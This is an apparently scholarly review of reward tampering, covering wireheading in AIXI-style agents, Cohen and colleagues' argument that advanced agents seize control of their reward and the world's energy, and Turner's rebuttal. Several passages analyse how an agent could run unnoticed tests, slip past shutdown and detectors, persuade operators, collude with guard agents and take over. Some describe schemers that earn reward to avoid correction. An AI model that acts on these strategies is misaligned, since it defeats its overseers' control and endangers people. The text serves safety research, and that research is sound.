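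Any deterministic agent, including one that forges its inputs, can be described as an observation-utility maximiser in the same way. The utility function assigns 1 to histories in which every action is the one that agent would take, and 0 to all others. The agent maximises this function by behaving as it already does. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent will tamper just from knowing that it is an observation-utility maximiser.

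History-based rewards don't in general prevent tampering with the reward function either, because once the agent has installed a new function, the old one no longer determines whether it gets reward. Designers would have to combine history-based rewards with one of the methods that protect the function.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Researchers have proposed similar changes to AIXI. Alex Mennen's post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) considers a version that maximises a function of its whole history. Such a function can penalise actions that look like wireheading, but Mennen objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. The post instead applies utility to the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses about the world:

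$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

U replaces the sum of rewards in Hutter's formula. It evaluates everything that happens when program q runs on the agent's actions, whether or not the agent observes it. Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading.

That is true only if U evaluates every program correctly. One program may simulate a room with a diamond in it and output the camera's view, while another may generate the same images without simulating any room. U has to detect the diamond in the first program and its absence in the second, and do the same for every program that could describe the world. Hibbard's agent has to match its descriptions to only one learned model, though even that is difficult.

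Wyeth and Hutter develop a rigorous theory of AIXI with a general utility function. They define utility for every possible history, including those that break off, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can change utility only slightly. They show why this condition is needed with an agent that can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Mennen's post contains essentially the same example and a similar condition.

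Whether AIXI's missing probability is read as ignorance or as death also affects what a program can compute. If the agent treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst about what follows, a program can, for suitable utility functions, compute a series of rising estimates that approach a policy's true value. This can fail if the agent instead treats the missing probability as death and some rewards are negative.

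Wyeth and Hutter do not address forged inputs. For a finite lifetime, one can rewrite Mennen's utility function U as a function of the history by averaging it over all the programs that fit the history, with AIXI's usual weights. Their general theory therefore covers both an agent that cares about real diamonds and one that is content with pictures of them. Knowing that an optimal policy exists is not enough to tell which of the two the designers have built.

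### Utility functions that favour delusion

A utility agent can even have a utility function that rewards delusion directly. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter return to their division of the state s into an inner state š and a delusion function d_s. If utility depends only on š, the agent has no incentive to interfere with its sensor. But the following is also a function of the state:

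$$u^{RL}(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

Here u′ gives the result of the game, and u^RL is the number the sensor reports. An agent with this function is formally a utility agent, but it behaves like a reward agent and makes its sensor always report +1.

No designer would choose this function, but an agent that learns its utility function from rewards might arrive at it. As long as the sensor works, the true function and the sensor-based one predict exactly the same rewards, so the agent can't tell them apart from experience. Suppose the agent starts by giving the true function a probability of 0.1% and the sensor-based function 0.01%. Once its rewards have ruled out every other candidate, the sensor-based function has a probability of about 9%. Rewards that arrive through a rewired sensor can only raise that probability, because the sensor-based function predicts them correctly.

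How much harm this does depends on what the agent has to give up to tamper. The chess agent wins 60% of its games and has to lose a game to rewire its sensor. If it averages over the two functions, it prefers rewiring only if the twin's probability exceeds 60%. If it could rewire the sensor without affecting the game, any probability above zero would be enough. The consistency constraint in value reinforcement learning would still forbid fixing the sensor at +1 after a loss, because the true function predicts −1 for a loss.

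Everitt and Hutter also consider functions that depend only slightly on the delusion. If rewiring the sensor can never change a state's utility by more than ε, the agent will give up at most ε of real utility to rewire it. They suggest building such functions by summing small contributions from every part of the agent's representation of the world. The sensor is a small part, so tampering with it would barely change the total. This requires that the representation be structured like the world and that people care about all parts of the world about equally. The approach might suit a goal such as making people happy wherever they live, but not the chess agent's goal, since the board is as small a part of the world as the sensor.

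## The 2022 argument that advanced agents take control of their reward

As long as a sensor works, an agent that learns its goal from rewards cannot tell whether the goal is to win the game or to make the sensor report a win. Everitt and Hutter mentioned this in 2016 as a weakness of value reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice this ambiguity, run an experiment to resolve it, and conclude that only the sensor matters. They argue that the agent would then outcompete people for the energy to protect its sensor.

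### The box and the camera

The argument begins with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the number on the box is always right, a bad outcome can't be blamed on designers who rewarded the wrong thing.

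In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the hosts ask why one couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen answers that there is no clear way to turn that sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly. Designers also can't give the agent an accurate model of the world, as they can give a chess program the rules of chess. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions lead to reward, and at least two models explain its experience equally well:

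- **The distal model:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **The proximal model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two models make identical predictions, so even a million ordinary steps do not change their relative plausibility. The agent can distinguish them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

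| Situation | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paper marked "1" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The test can have only one result, because the program computes the reward from the camera's image. The agent can make the image differ from the box, but its reward will always follow the image. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers, and no observation can refute that.

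In other possible proximal models, the reward equals the number that travels down a wire after the program has read the image, or the number in a memory cell. The agent doesn't have to choose between these models, since all of them predict that a paper marked "1" will produce a reward of 1.

The designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding up paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The distal model would stay the same, and the proximal model would become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". This new proximal model is slightly more complicated but fits all the data. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to disregard the proximal model, and would like researchers to study the idea.

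The argument does not depend on a box, because an agent can influence its reward channel in other ways. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent gets its reward when its camera detects a smiling person, and it glues a photograph of one to the lens. A chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success could arrange to receive those words.

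### From six assumptions to conflict

Cohen and colleagues state six assumptions:

| | Short name | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypotheses | A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of explanations for how its environment works at least as well as a person does. |
| 2 | Rational learning | An advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts accordingly. |
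| 3 | No strong bias | An advanced agent probably doesn't start with a large bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. |
| 4 | Cheap tests | An experiment that separates the two models costs little according to both of them. |
| 5 | Possibility | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions. |
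| 6 | Winning | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. |

The first five steps lead to intervention:

1. The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. People can think of both models, so the agent does too (assumption 1).
2. Both models fit every past reward, and the agent has no strong bias against the proximal one (assumption 3). It takes both seriously.
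3. The models recommend different plans, so the agent could earn more if it knew which was right. It weighs this benefit against the cost of finding out (assumption 2).
4. Finding out costs little (assumption 4), and the agent has a long future in which to use the answer. It runs the test.
5. The reward follows the camera. The agent drops the distal model and sets out to control what the camera sees.

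Three more lead to conflict with people:

6. The agent wants the camera to see a 1 at every future step. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere, and more energy can always make interference a little less likely.
7. No theoretical argument shows that the agent couldn't gain control of the world's energy, so it probably can (assumption 5).
8. People need some of that energy, for example to grow food. The agent probably wins the contest (assumption 6) and leaves them none.

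The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument for general readers, describes the result as competition for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agent would explore enough to become confident that it had a delusion box. In the 2022 argument, the exploration follows from assumptions 2 and 4. The disputes over assumptions 1 and 3 concern what trained agents aim at. The best-known challenge is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The other four assumptions concern what a reward maximiser would do.

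### When the test is worth its cost

Whether a rational agent runs the test depends on how long it has left to use the result. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 5%. Honest work earns 0.8 per step, and control of the camera would earn 1.0 if the proximal model is right. The test takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing, so it costs 8 units of reward. With N steps left, the expected gain is

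$$0.05\times(1.0-0.8)\times(N-10)=0.01\,(N-10)$$

| Steps left | Expected gain | Cost | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 8 | no |
| 810 | 8 | 8 | indifferent |
| 10,000 | about 100 | 8 | yes |

In general, let p be the probability of the proximal model, r the honest reward per step and k the length of the test. The test pays if

$$p\,(1-r)\,(N-k)>k\,r$$

If the test takes one step instead of ten, the break-even point falls from 810 steps to 81. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, the break-even point rises to about 40 billion steps. In Cohen's example of a test that isn't worthwhile, one hypothesis is a billion times less likely than its rival, and the agent considers only its next five rewards.

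Discounting has a similar effect. For an agent with an unlimited future and the same numbers, the ten-step test is worth running only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.9988, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would never run it.

### Rational learning and cheap tests

The best evidence against the assumption that advanced agents learn rationally comes from Cohen, who has designed an advanced agent that violates it by being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Training that keeps a language model close to human text may also violate the assumption by accident. Cohen replies that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent unless someone tries to build one. An agent can hardly act with great competence in the world if it chooses irrationally which facts to investigate. For example, an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games fifty times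 each must spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns points.

This is persuasive for agents that learn during deployment, but rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will run the test, since even AIXI may stop exploring too early. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. A sensible agent therefore leaves some things untested, so the argument needs assumption 4 to ensure that the agent tests the camera.

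The most serious objection to cheap tests is that somebody may be watching. Operators who see an agent hold paper in front of its camera may switch it off. Suppose they do so with probability d, after which the agent earns nothing. Over a very long future, an agent that runs the test expects an average of 0.81 per step if it survives, because it has a 95% chance of going back to 0.8 and a 5% chance of rising to 1. An agent that doesn't run the test gets 0.8. The test therefore pays only if

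$$(1-d)\times0.81>0.8\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;d<1.2\%$$

A longer future doesn't help here, because it raises the cost of being switched off as much as the benefit of knowing.

Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. Anyone who says that none exists is making a claim about every action open to the agent, and Cohen puts the burden of proof on them. The operators would have to foresee and block every possible test, while the agent needs only one that nobody notices, such as a disturbance in a single frame of video. The reply is strong for an agent that acts freely in the real world but weak for a program that can only choose chess moves, which Cohen accepts would struggle to run an experiment at all.

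The agent must also believe that a test would lose it little reward, whether or not that is true. An agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can weigh expected gains and losses perfectly and still never touch the camera, because it expects the test to lose too much reward.

In a follow-up essay, Cohen conceded that the argument should have included a seventh assumption, that a test is possible. If the agent stops receiving rewards, for instance, the two models never again make different predictions. (Cohen adds that an impossible test could be treated as infinitely expensive, and so as a failure of assumption 4.) Without a test, the agent would maximise an average of the two models, weighted by their probabilities. It would still put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it with vast resources, but it would also try to raise the number on the box.

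With the numbers above, control of the camera adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to this average, so the agent would accept a fall of up to about 0.01 in the number on the box to gain that control. Tampering therefore doesn't require a test, but the test removes the agent's remaining reason to care about the box.

### Gaining power and beating opponents

Assumption 5 infers that something is probably possible from the lack of an argument that it is impossible, which is a large step. We have no proof that a determined group couldn't take over the world, but one of the podcast's hosts remarks that large groups have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is very hard and doesn't expect systems of human ability to manage it. The claim is about agents far more capable than any human group, which could arrive decades after human-level systems.

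Cohen also argues that access to people may be all the agent needs. The essay cites a 2002 role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to persuade people by text to stop restricting its access to the world. Two of the three people who played the operator gave in, although they had expected to hold out. Because this was a game with only three participants, it is slight evidence about real operators, and even weaker evidence about what an agent could do with the access afterwards.

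Closer supervision may not make the necessary actions impossible. Cohen imagines an ideal detector for a system whose designers never give a reward above 0.9. If the agent's model predicts a reward of 1, the agent must be planning to interfere. Designers who then shut the agent down are safe. But if they let it search for plans that don't set off the detector, it will look for a way to give itself as much reward as it can without being noticed. Cohen expects that such a plan would usually exist, for the same reasons that a takeover plan would exist without a detector. Assumption 5 does fail where designers can give a real argument that the necessary actions are impossible, as they might for an agent in a sealed room.

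Assumption 6 sounds almost true by definition, and Cohen agrees, saying it amounts to the claim that a "dangerously advanced" AI is a coherent idea. The more skilled player doesn't always win, since a chess master can lose to a beginner after giving up enough pieces. But the assumption applies only if winning is possible, so a large human advantage in resources counts against assumption 5 instead.

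Cohen argues that having advanced agents on people's side might not protect them, because agents built the same way would also satisfy the first four assumptions and so would take control of their own rewards if they could. The most advanced agent could offer to run a program that secures the maximum reward for all of them forever, and the others would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could also cooperate, because a system that deflects comets, for example, would protect both. Cohen considers it unstable to give one agent the goal of thwarting the other, since the first to gain an advantage, such as the trust of the people they both talk to, would probably keep it.

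The offer has to be believable, however. A guard that earns 0.9 per step for honest work should accept only if it is more than 90% confident of receiving the maximum reward afterwards. It should be even more reluctant if its operators give high rewards for reporting such offers. The reply also assumes that the guards maximise long-term reward, so it doesn't cover guards that care only about their next few rewards or that imitate people.

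### Why a little more certainty would justify unlimited resources

One reader of Cohen's essay accepted that advanced agents may intervene in their rewards but objected to step 6, not seeing how catastrophe followed without further assumptions. An agent with a piece of paper in front of its camera already gets a reward of 1, so it is not obvious why it would also seek the world's energy.

Cohen answers that the agent can never be completely sure of keeping its reward. If it can use more energy to raise the probability of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will. Nothing else affects its objective, so it has no better use for the energy, and even a tiny benefit is worth any amount of it.

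The size of the benefit depends on the horizon. If a failure would cost the agent all its remaining reward, this improvement is worth 9 × 10⁻⁷ of the total:

| Steps left | Expected gain in reward |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000045 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 |
| 1 million | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 900,000 |

The gain is positive in every row, so a shorter horizon doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to stop. A large enough penalty for using energy would. With a million steps left, a penalty of one unit of reward would outweigh the gain from this particular improvement. But Cohen doesn't see how to build a dislike of using energy into the agent. If the designers subtracted the penalty from the number on the box, an agent that controlled the camera would never receive the lower reward.

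Seizing power takes time, so the horizon and discounting matter much more. Suppose the agent must give up all reward for k steps to secure a reward of 1 forever, and honest work would earn 0.8 per step. With discount factor γ, seizing power yields more only if γᵏ > 0.8. For γ = 0.99 the agent must finish within 22 steps, while for γ = 0.999999 it can take about 223,000. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future can take any finite number of steps. These limits are somewhat too strict for an agent that keeps working honestly while it prepares, because it gives up less reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the 2022 paper on this point, and considers AI systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous because any plan to take control of humanity would probably be long and complex.

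Because reward is bounded, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is high enough, as with the chess agent's rewired sensor. If a failed attempt earns nothing, an agent that safely earns 0.99 per step from honest work needs a better than 99% chance of success. Assumption 6 makes winning only "likely", which may not be enough for an agent that already does well.

A similar limit applies to the last remaining resources. Suppose the agent has taken over, and its remaining risk is one in a million. Seizing the last farms could cut that risk to one in ten million, but the agent should leave them alone if the attempt carries even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The conclusion that people would have no energy left therefore requires both that the agent wins and that resistance becomes almost completely harmless to it.

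These calculations treat a reward of 0 as the worst outcome. Ebtekar and Cohen study an agent that believes rewards could fall as low as −L, although the true ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. Suppose L is 99 and honest work earns 0.8. A new plan that would otherwise earn a reward of 1 is worth trying only if the chance of the worst outcome is below 0.2%, compared with 20% if the worst outcome is 0. In the interview, Cohen gives a milder version of this argument for why an agent with almost certain reward would avoid breaking open its own computer. The same caution should apply to a planetary comet defence, which would be just as unprecedented.

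The agent might not be content with energy that people don't need, either. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that control of the reward channel can be a motive for conflict separate from the desire for physical resources. It suggests that letting AI systems expand into space could reduce conflict on Earth in the near term, but it calls the overall effect ambiguous because human control would become more indirect. In the example of the box, energy supplies elsewhere would not end the conflict as long as people could still remove the paper from the camera.

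### Cohen's own odds

Cohen wrote the follow-up essay for a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, and set out to show that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is above 35%. Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail if at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. These estimates are deliberately more optimistic than Cohen's true credences.

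| Assumption | Credence that it fails for at least a given share of these agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Hypotheses | 10% for a share of 5% |
| 2. Rational learning | 40% for a share of 40%; 10% for 80%; 5% for 90% |
| 3. No strong bias | 25% for a share of 35%; 10% for 75%; 3% for 90% |
| 4. Cheap tests | 30% for a share of 30%; 10% for 70%; 3% for 90% |
| 5. Possibility | 15% for a share of 10% |
| 6. Winning | 5% for a share of 1% |

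Cohen thus thinks the assumptions most likely to fail are that the agent learns rationally, that it has no strong bias, and that its tests sacrifice little reward. All three belong to the steps that lead to intervention. He has much less doubt about the two assumptions behind the conflict over resources.

People survive by this route only if every dangerously advanced agent that such groups run violates at least one of the assumptions. Cohen gives this a probability of 10%. The probability is low because a single agent that satisfies all of them is enough for disaster. If ten agents each had an independent 80% chance of violating some assumption, the chance that all ten did so would be 11%. Agents built by similar methods would probably not be independent, which would raise that chance.

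The essay adds this 10% to the other ways of surviving:

- 20% that governments successfully ban dangerous agents
- 28% that a smaller group stops everyone from deploying them
- 3% that hardly anyone is careless enough to run one

The figures total 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding them treats the routes as mutually exclusive, which again makes the estimate more optimistic.

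The estimate depends partly on how it is structured. If each of the argument's six assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being true, all six would hold only 53% of the time. Cohen instead assumes catastrophe unless something prevents it. One reader observed that uncertainty about the individual factors tends to lower the estimated risk in the first kind of model and can raise it in the second.

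### What peer review certified

In the essay, Cohen cited the paper's publication as a reason to take the argument seriously. He called it the only peer-reviewed argument that existential catastrophe from AI is likely, and wrote that professional computer scientists had certified it as valid. Readers commented more on this appeal to peer review than on some of the argument's assumptions. One critic replied that peer review shows roughly that the author isn't an obvious crank and that people in the field would find the argument interesting.

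Cohen answered that reviewers do aim to certify validity, though they sometimes fail, and offered to bet on a survey of computer scientists. A critic declined the bet and argued that papers often contain mistakes but are rarely retracted, that reviewers would have to check code to establish validity, and that authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. Cohen replied that science always assumes some trust and that the better venues set a higher standard. Other readers welcomed the publication because it would carry weight with people outside the field.

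Both sides were arguing about whether reviewers check that conclusions follow from premises. A valid argument can still have false premises, and the paper presents its premises as assumptions. Reviewers never assessed the credences, because these appeared only in the essay. Cohen changed the essay's title after a reader remarked that it seemed to suggest that they had. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the paper in narrower terms, as a peer-reviewed "limiting-case analysis" of an advanced agent that intervenes in its own reward.

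## Whether trained agents aim at reward at all

The 2022 argument concerns an agent that works out where its reward comes from and picks the actions that bring the most reward. AIXI is defined to do this, but a trained neural network may not. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a network during training, and that this gives no general reason to expect the trained network to pursue reward.

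Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. To tell whether a robot that collects a reward each time it puts trash in a bin is one, we would have to see what it does when it can have only the reward or only the clean room. A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't learn a model of the world to plan with.

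### What a policy-gradient update does

Suppose the robot can either bin a piece of trash, for a reward of 1, or press its trainer's reward button, for a reward of 10. At the start of training it presses the button with a probability of one in a million. After each action a in situation s, REINFORCE changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

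Here r is the reward received and α is the learning rate, a small number that limits the size of each step. The gradient is the direction that makes action a more likely. The formula includes only the action the robot took, not what the other action would have earned.

In 10,000 steps, the robot has about a 1% chance of ever pressing the button. In the other 99% of runs, every update favours binning trash, and the reward of 10 has no effect. A planner that knew the button gives 10 and binning trash gives 1 would press the button immediately.

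The result is different if the robot presses the button by accident. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one adjustable number per action, a single press multiplies the odds of pressing again by about seven. After seven presses, the robot would press the button about as often as it bins trash. Turner accepts that early accidents could teach this habit, and advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can foresee how pressing the button would affect the agent itself.

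Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that maximises reward, but they require it to try everything. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would eventually send you there to take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply. The REALab agents likewise failed to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away.

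### What training strengthens

Turner's account of what the network learns instead is more speculative. For example, someone goes out for pizza thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends. The pizza tastes good, and the reward makes these thoughts more likely to guide future behaviour. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made them slightly more of a reward optimizer.

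Turner supposes that the robot's network mostly processes information about trash, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens those computations. When the robot later learns what the button does, nothing in its network favours pressing it. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button and leave the trash lying around, which is bad by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a realistic agent that keeps its utility function for the same reason.

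Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours pursuing reward, the goal and red objects equally. When asked why a network wouldn't think about reward from the beginning, Turner asks why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't think about making the walls blue.

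This works well for a robot with one task, but less well for an agent that trains on thousands, because the walls and goals vary from task to task while reward is common to all of them. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might therefore strengthen thinking about reward, but adds that it would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much. Turner also grants that AIXI would take control of its reward, but dismisses this as irrelevant in practice because no known training process has AIXI as its limit. Turner makes a good case that being trained with reward doesn't imply pursuing it, but offers only a plausible story about what a particular training process produces.

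### Learning what a new game rewards

Cohen's reply defends the first assumption of the 2022 paper, that an advanced agent comes up with explanations for its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does. Cohen agrees that a program could become superb at chess without any such explanation, but argues that an agent given fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games could not excel at them without one.

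In a minimal version, each game has four buttons, and one of them, chosen at random, scores a point. A policy that ignores the score averages 12.5 points in 50 attempts, whatever it learned from earlier games. A policy that tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that scores averages 48.5. It can do this with fixed weights, because it learns which button scores from the points it observes during the game. Training that rewards success across many such games will favour the second policy.

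In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen suggests avoiding the word "reward", since people use it differently. Cohen's argument is about an agent that treats certain observations as evidence about its goal and could interfere with them. A successful agent forms ideas about what produces success, tests them and does what works. If the score measures success, Cohen sees no difference between this and deliberately maximising reward. An agent that has found this strategy effective in games should at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. Cohen thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

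The example shows that habits like the trash robot's are not enough for a general agent. But it assumes that the agent sees its reward, or something that stands in for it, while acting. REINFORCE uses the reward r to update the network, which doesn't need to take r as an input. Cohen expects agents that can't see their reward after deployment to be of limited use in some settings, but they could still be useful in others.

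### Pursuing a score as a means

People work out how a game awards points and try to score as many as possible. They may do this because they are competitive or enjoy games, without wanting to hack the score counter. One reader of Cohen's follow-up essay made a similar point about a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk declines them because they would replace the goals that meditation serves.

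Cohen answered that we can work out what follows from an agent's attempt to maximise its reward, whatever its deeper motive. Similarly, if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in.

This is a good answer if the agent tries to maximise reward everywhere, including where it could forge it. The video games don't show that it does, because in each game the number on the screen equals the points earned, so a policy that aims to win and a policy that aims to see a high number both average 48.5. An agent that aims to win reads the score to learn how to win, and has no reason to alter the display. The example therefore supports the first assumption, but how the agent treats forged scores depends on the third, which concerns its bias between the distal and proximal models.

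An agent that doesn't care about reward may still seize the reward channel. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop people from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. A reward maximiser would hold the button down forever, while Pope's agent would make sure that nobody could press it, then go back to throwing away trash. In both cases the trainer loses control of the button. The current-reward-function agent that walks around the user in the gridworld has the same motive as Pope's agent.

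### Chess players and agents in the physical world

An inductive bias is a learner's preference among explanations that fit the data equally well. The third assumption is that an advanced agent probably has no large bias towards the distal model (the box) over the proximal one (the camera). Universal agents prefer short programs, so their bias depends on how long each model's description is.

For a program that has only observed chess positions, the distal model is that reward comes from winning at chess. The proximal model also has to include a planet, a computer that simulates the game and a memory cell that records the winner. Cohen accepts that the bias toward the distal model would be huge here and that the assumption would fail. An agent that does useful work in the physical world, by contrast, has to model cameras, wires and computers anyway, so either explanation only has to pick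 out one item in its existing model.

The ten-step camera test, with the same rewards as before, shows how large the difference has to be. If the agent considers only the proximal and distal models, and the proximal model needs b more bits, then the proximal model's prior probability is 1/(1 + 2ᵇ).

| Extra bits in the proximal model | Its probability | Steps the agent must have left for the test to pay |
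|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | more than 90 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 41,000 |
| 20 | one in a million | about 42 million |
| 100 | one in 10³⁰ | about 5 × 10³¹ |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so the bias that prevents the test requires only a small difference in length between the models, even though it is a large ratio of probabilities. Describing a planet surely takes more than a hundred bits, but pointing to the camera's image instead of the box may take no extra bits. If the designers want something vaguer than a number on a box, such as a satisfied customer, the proximal model might even be shorter.

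Cohen expects most advanced agents to resemble the worker in the physical world more than the chess program. People now find small artificial problems with useful answers and have AI work on them. AlphaTensor, for example, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. An agent capable enough to be dangerous could find such problems itself, so its operators would gain little by confining it to one. Many developers will also start from a pre-trained model of the world, to which physical explanations add little complexity. Cohen adds that an agent that rejected the proximal model without evidence would probably reject other reasonable ideas too, which would make it less competent in general.

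Existing agents are often dogmatic in this sense. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In the interview, Cohen calls such cases a failure to keep an open mind about hypotheses that fit past experience equally well. He expects more advanced agents to try one goal and then update on the result. They can update this way only if they still see their reward.

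Description length may also be the wrong measure for a neural network. Even for a universal agent, the choice of programming language can shift the comparison by any fixed number of bits. Turner expects a network to learn most easily what builds on concepts it already uses, so the order of learning could matter more than which explanation is shorter. A network that learned to care about trash before it had any concept of a reward signal might never switch, even if switching took very few bits.

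### What people can tell us

Most people understand reward without making it their main goal, and this is Turner's main evidence that a learner can do so. On this account, people learn values such as caring about dogs through reinforcement, and because of these values they don't want to become addicts. Turner admits that some people strongly value reward for its own sake, and also guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That looks very much like the choice that defines a reward optimizer, although Turner doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.

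Cohen replies that people aren't pure reinforcement learners. They feel attracted to others before any romantic contact could have rewarded the attraction, and infants show many other innate behaviours. If many human goals come directly from genes, we should expect people not to give them all up for dopamine, and their refusal is little evidence about an agent that learns all its goals from reward. Cohen suspects that some instincts evolved to block shortcuts to reward, such as our disgust at chewing food and spitting it out when we are full.

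A reader objected that Cohen had misdescribed Turner and Pope's theory, which includes hard-wired reward circuits and learning by prediction as well as reinforcement. The correction is fair but doesn't fully answer Cohen. A hard-wired reward circuit can shape a goal only after the person has done something that triggers it, and Cohen's examples are desires that people have before they do any such thing.

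The rats with electrodes in their brains pressed the button despite their innate drives. This fits Turner's warning about accidental presses and counts somewhat against the idea that instincts protect animals from shortcuts, though rats never had the chance to evolve defenses against electrodes.

Both sides also appeal to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, though few people make that their aim. Turner concludes that selecting agents for something doesn't by itself produce agents that pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow, crude optimiser that hasn't finished optimising humans, whereas future learning algorithms will discard policies that miss out on reward much faster. Here Cohen grants Turner's logical point but relies on a prediction about how thoroughly future training will optimise, which the evolution of one species can't settle.

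### Different motives that earn the same reward

Turner has since withdrawn one argument, that systems would have no concept of reward early in training, when their main goals formed. Language models' pretraining data includes text about reward and about AIs that pursue it, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that already exist. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one. The prediction would fail if a model chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having told or deliberately trained it to. Turner doesn't count models that write a test's expected answers into their code as reward optimizers, because they may only be finding an unintended solution.

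Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat training as a process that selects motives by the behaviour they cause. They describe three kinds of AI that could all earn the highest possible reward in training:

- **Reward-seekers** aim for the reward itself, or for something closely tied to it.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and earn reward so that training preserves them and their developers deploy them.
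- **Kludges** have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reward model in another.

These motives earn the same reward in training, so the result depends on which of them a network forms most easily. There are vastly more long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which favours schemers, models that seek reward as a means to such goals. But a reward-seeker needs less computation, because it doesn't have to reason from a distant goal back to reward. Narrow habits need even less, but they don't help with a new kind of task. If the model has no habit for a task but knows what would score well, training strengthens a more general motive. This resembles Cohen's video-game argument, but the conclusion depends on how varied the training is. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a separate motive for each may be enough.

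The model also shows that training doesn't favour all proximal goals equally. An AI might want a high number in the log files that record its reward. Training reinforces this motive if the AI raises the number by passing more tests, but not if it edits the logs and leaves the reward used in training unchanged. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that the model leaves out an important influence, which is that an AI may change its motives by reflecting on them.

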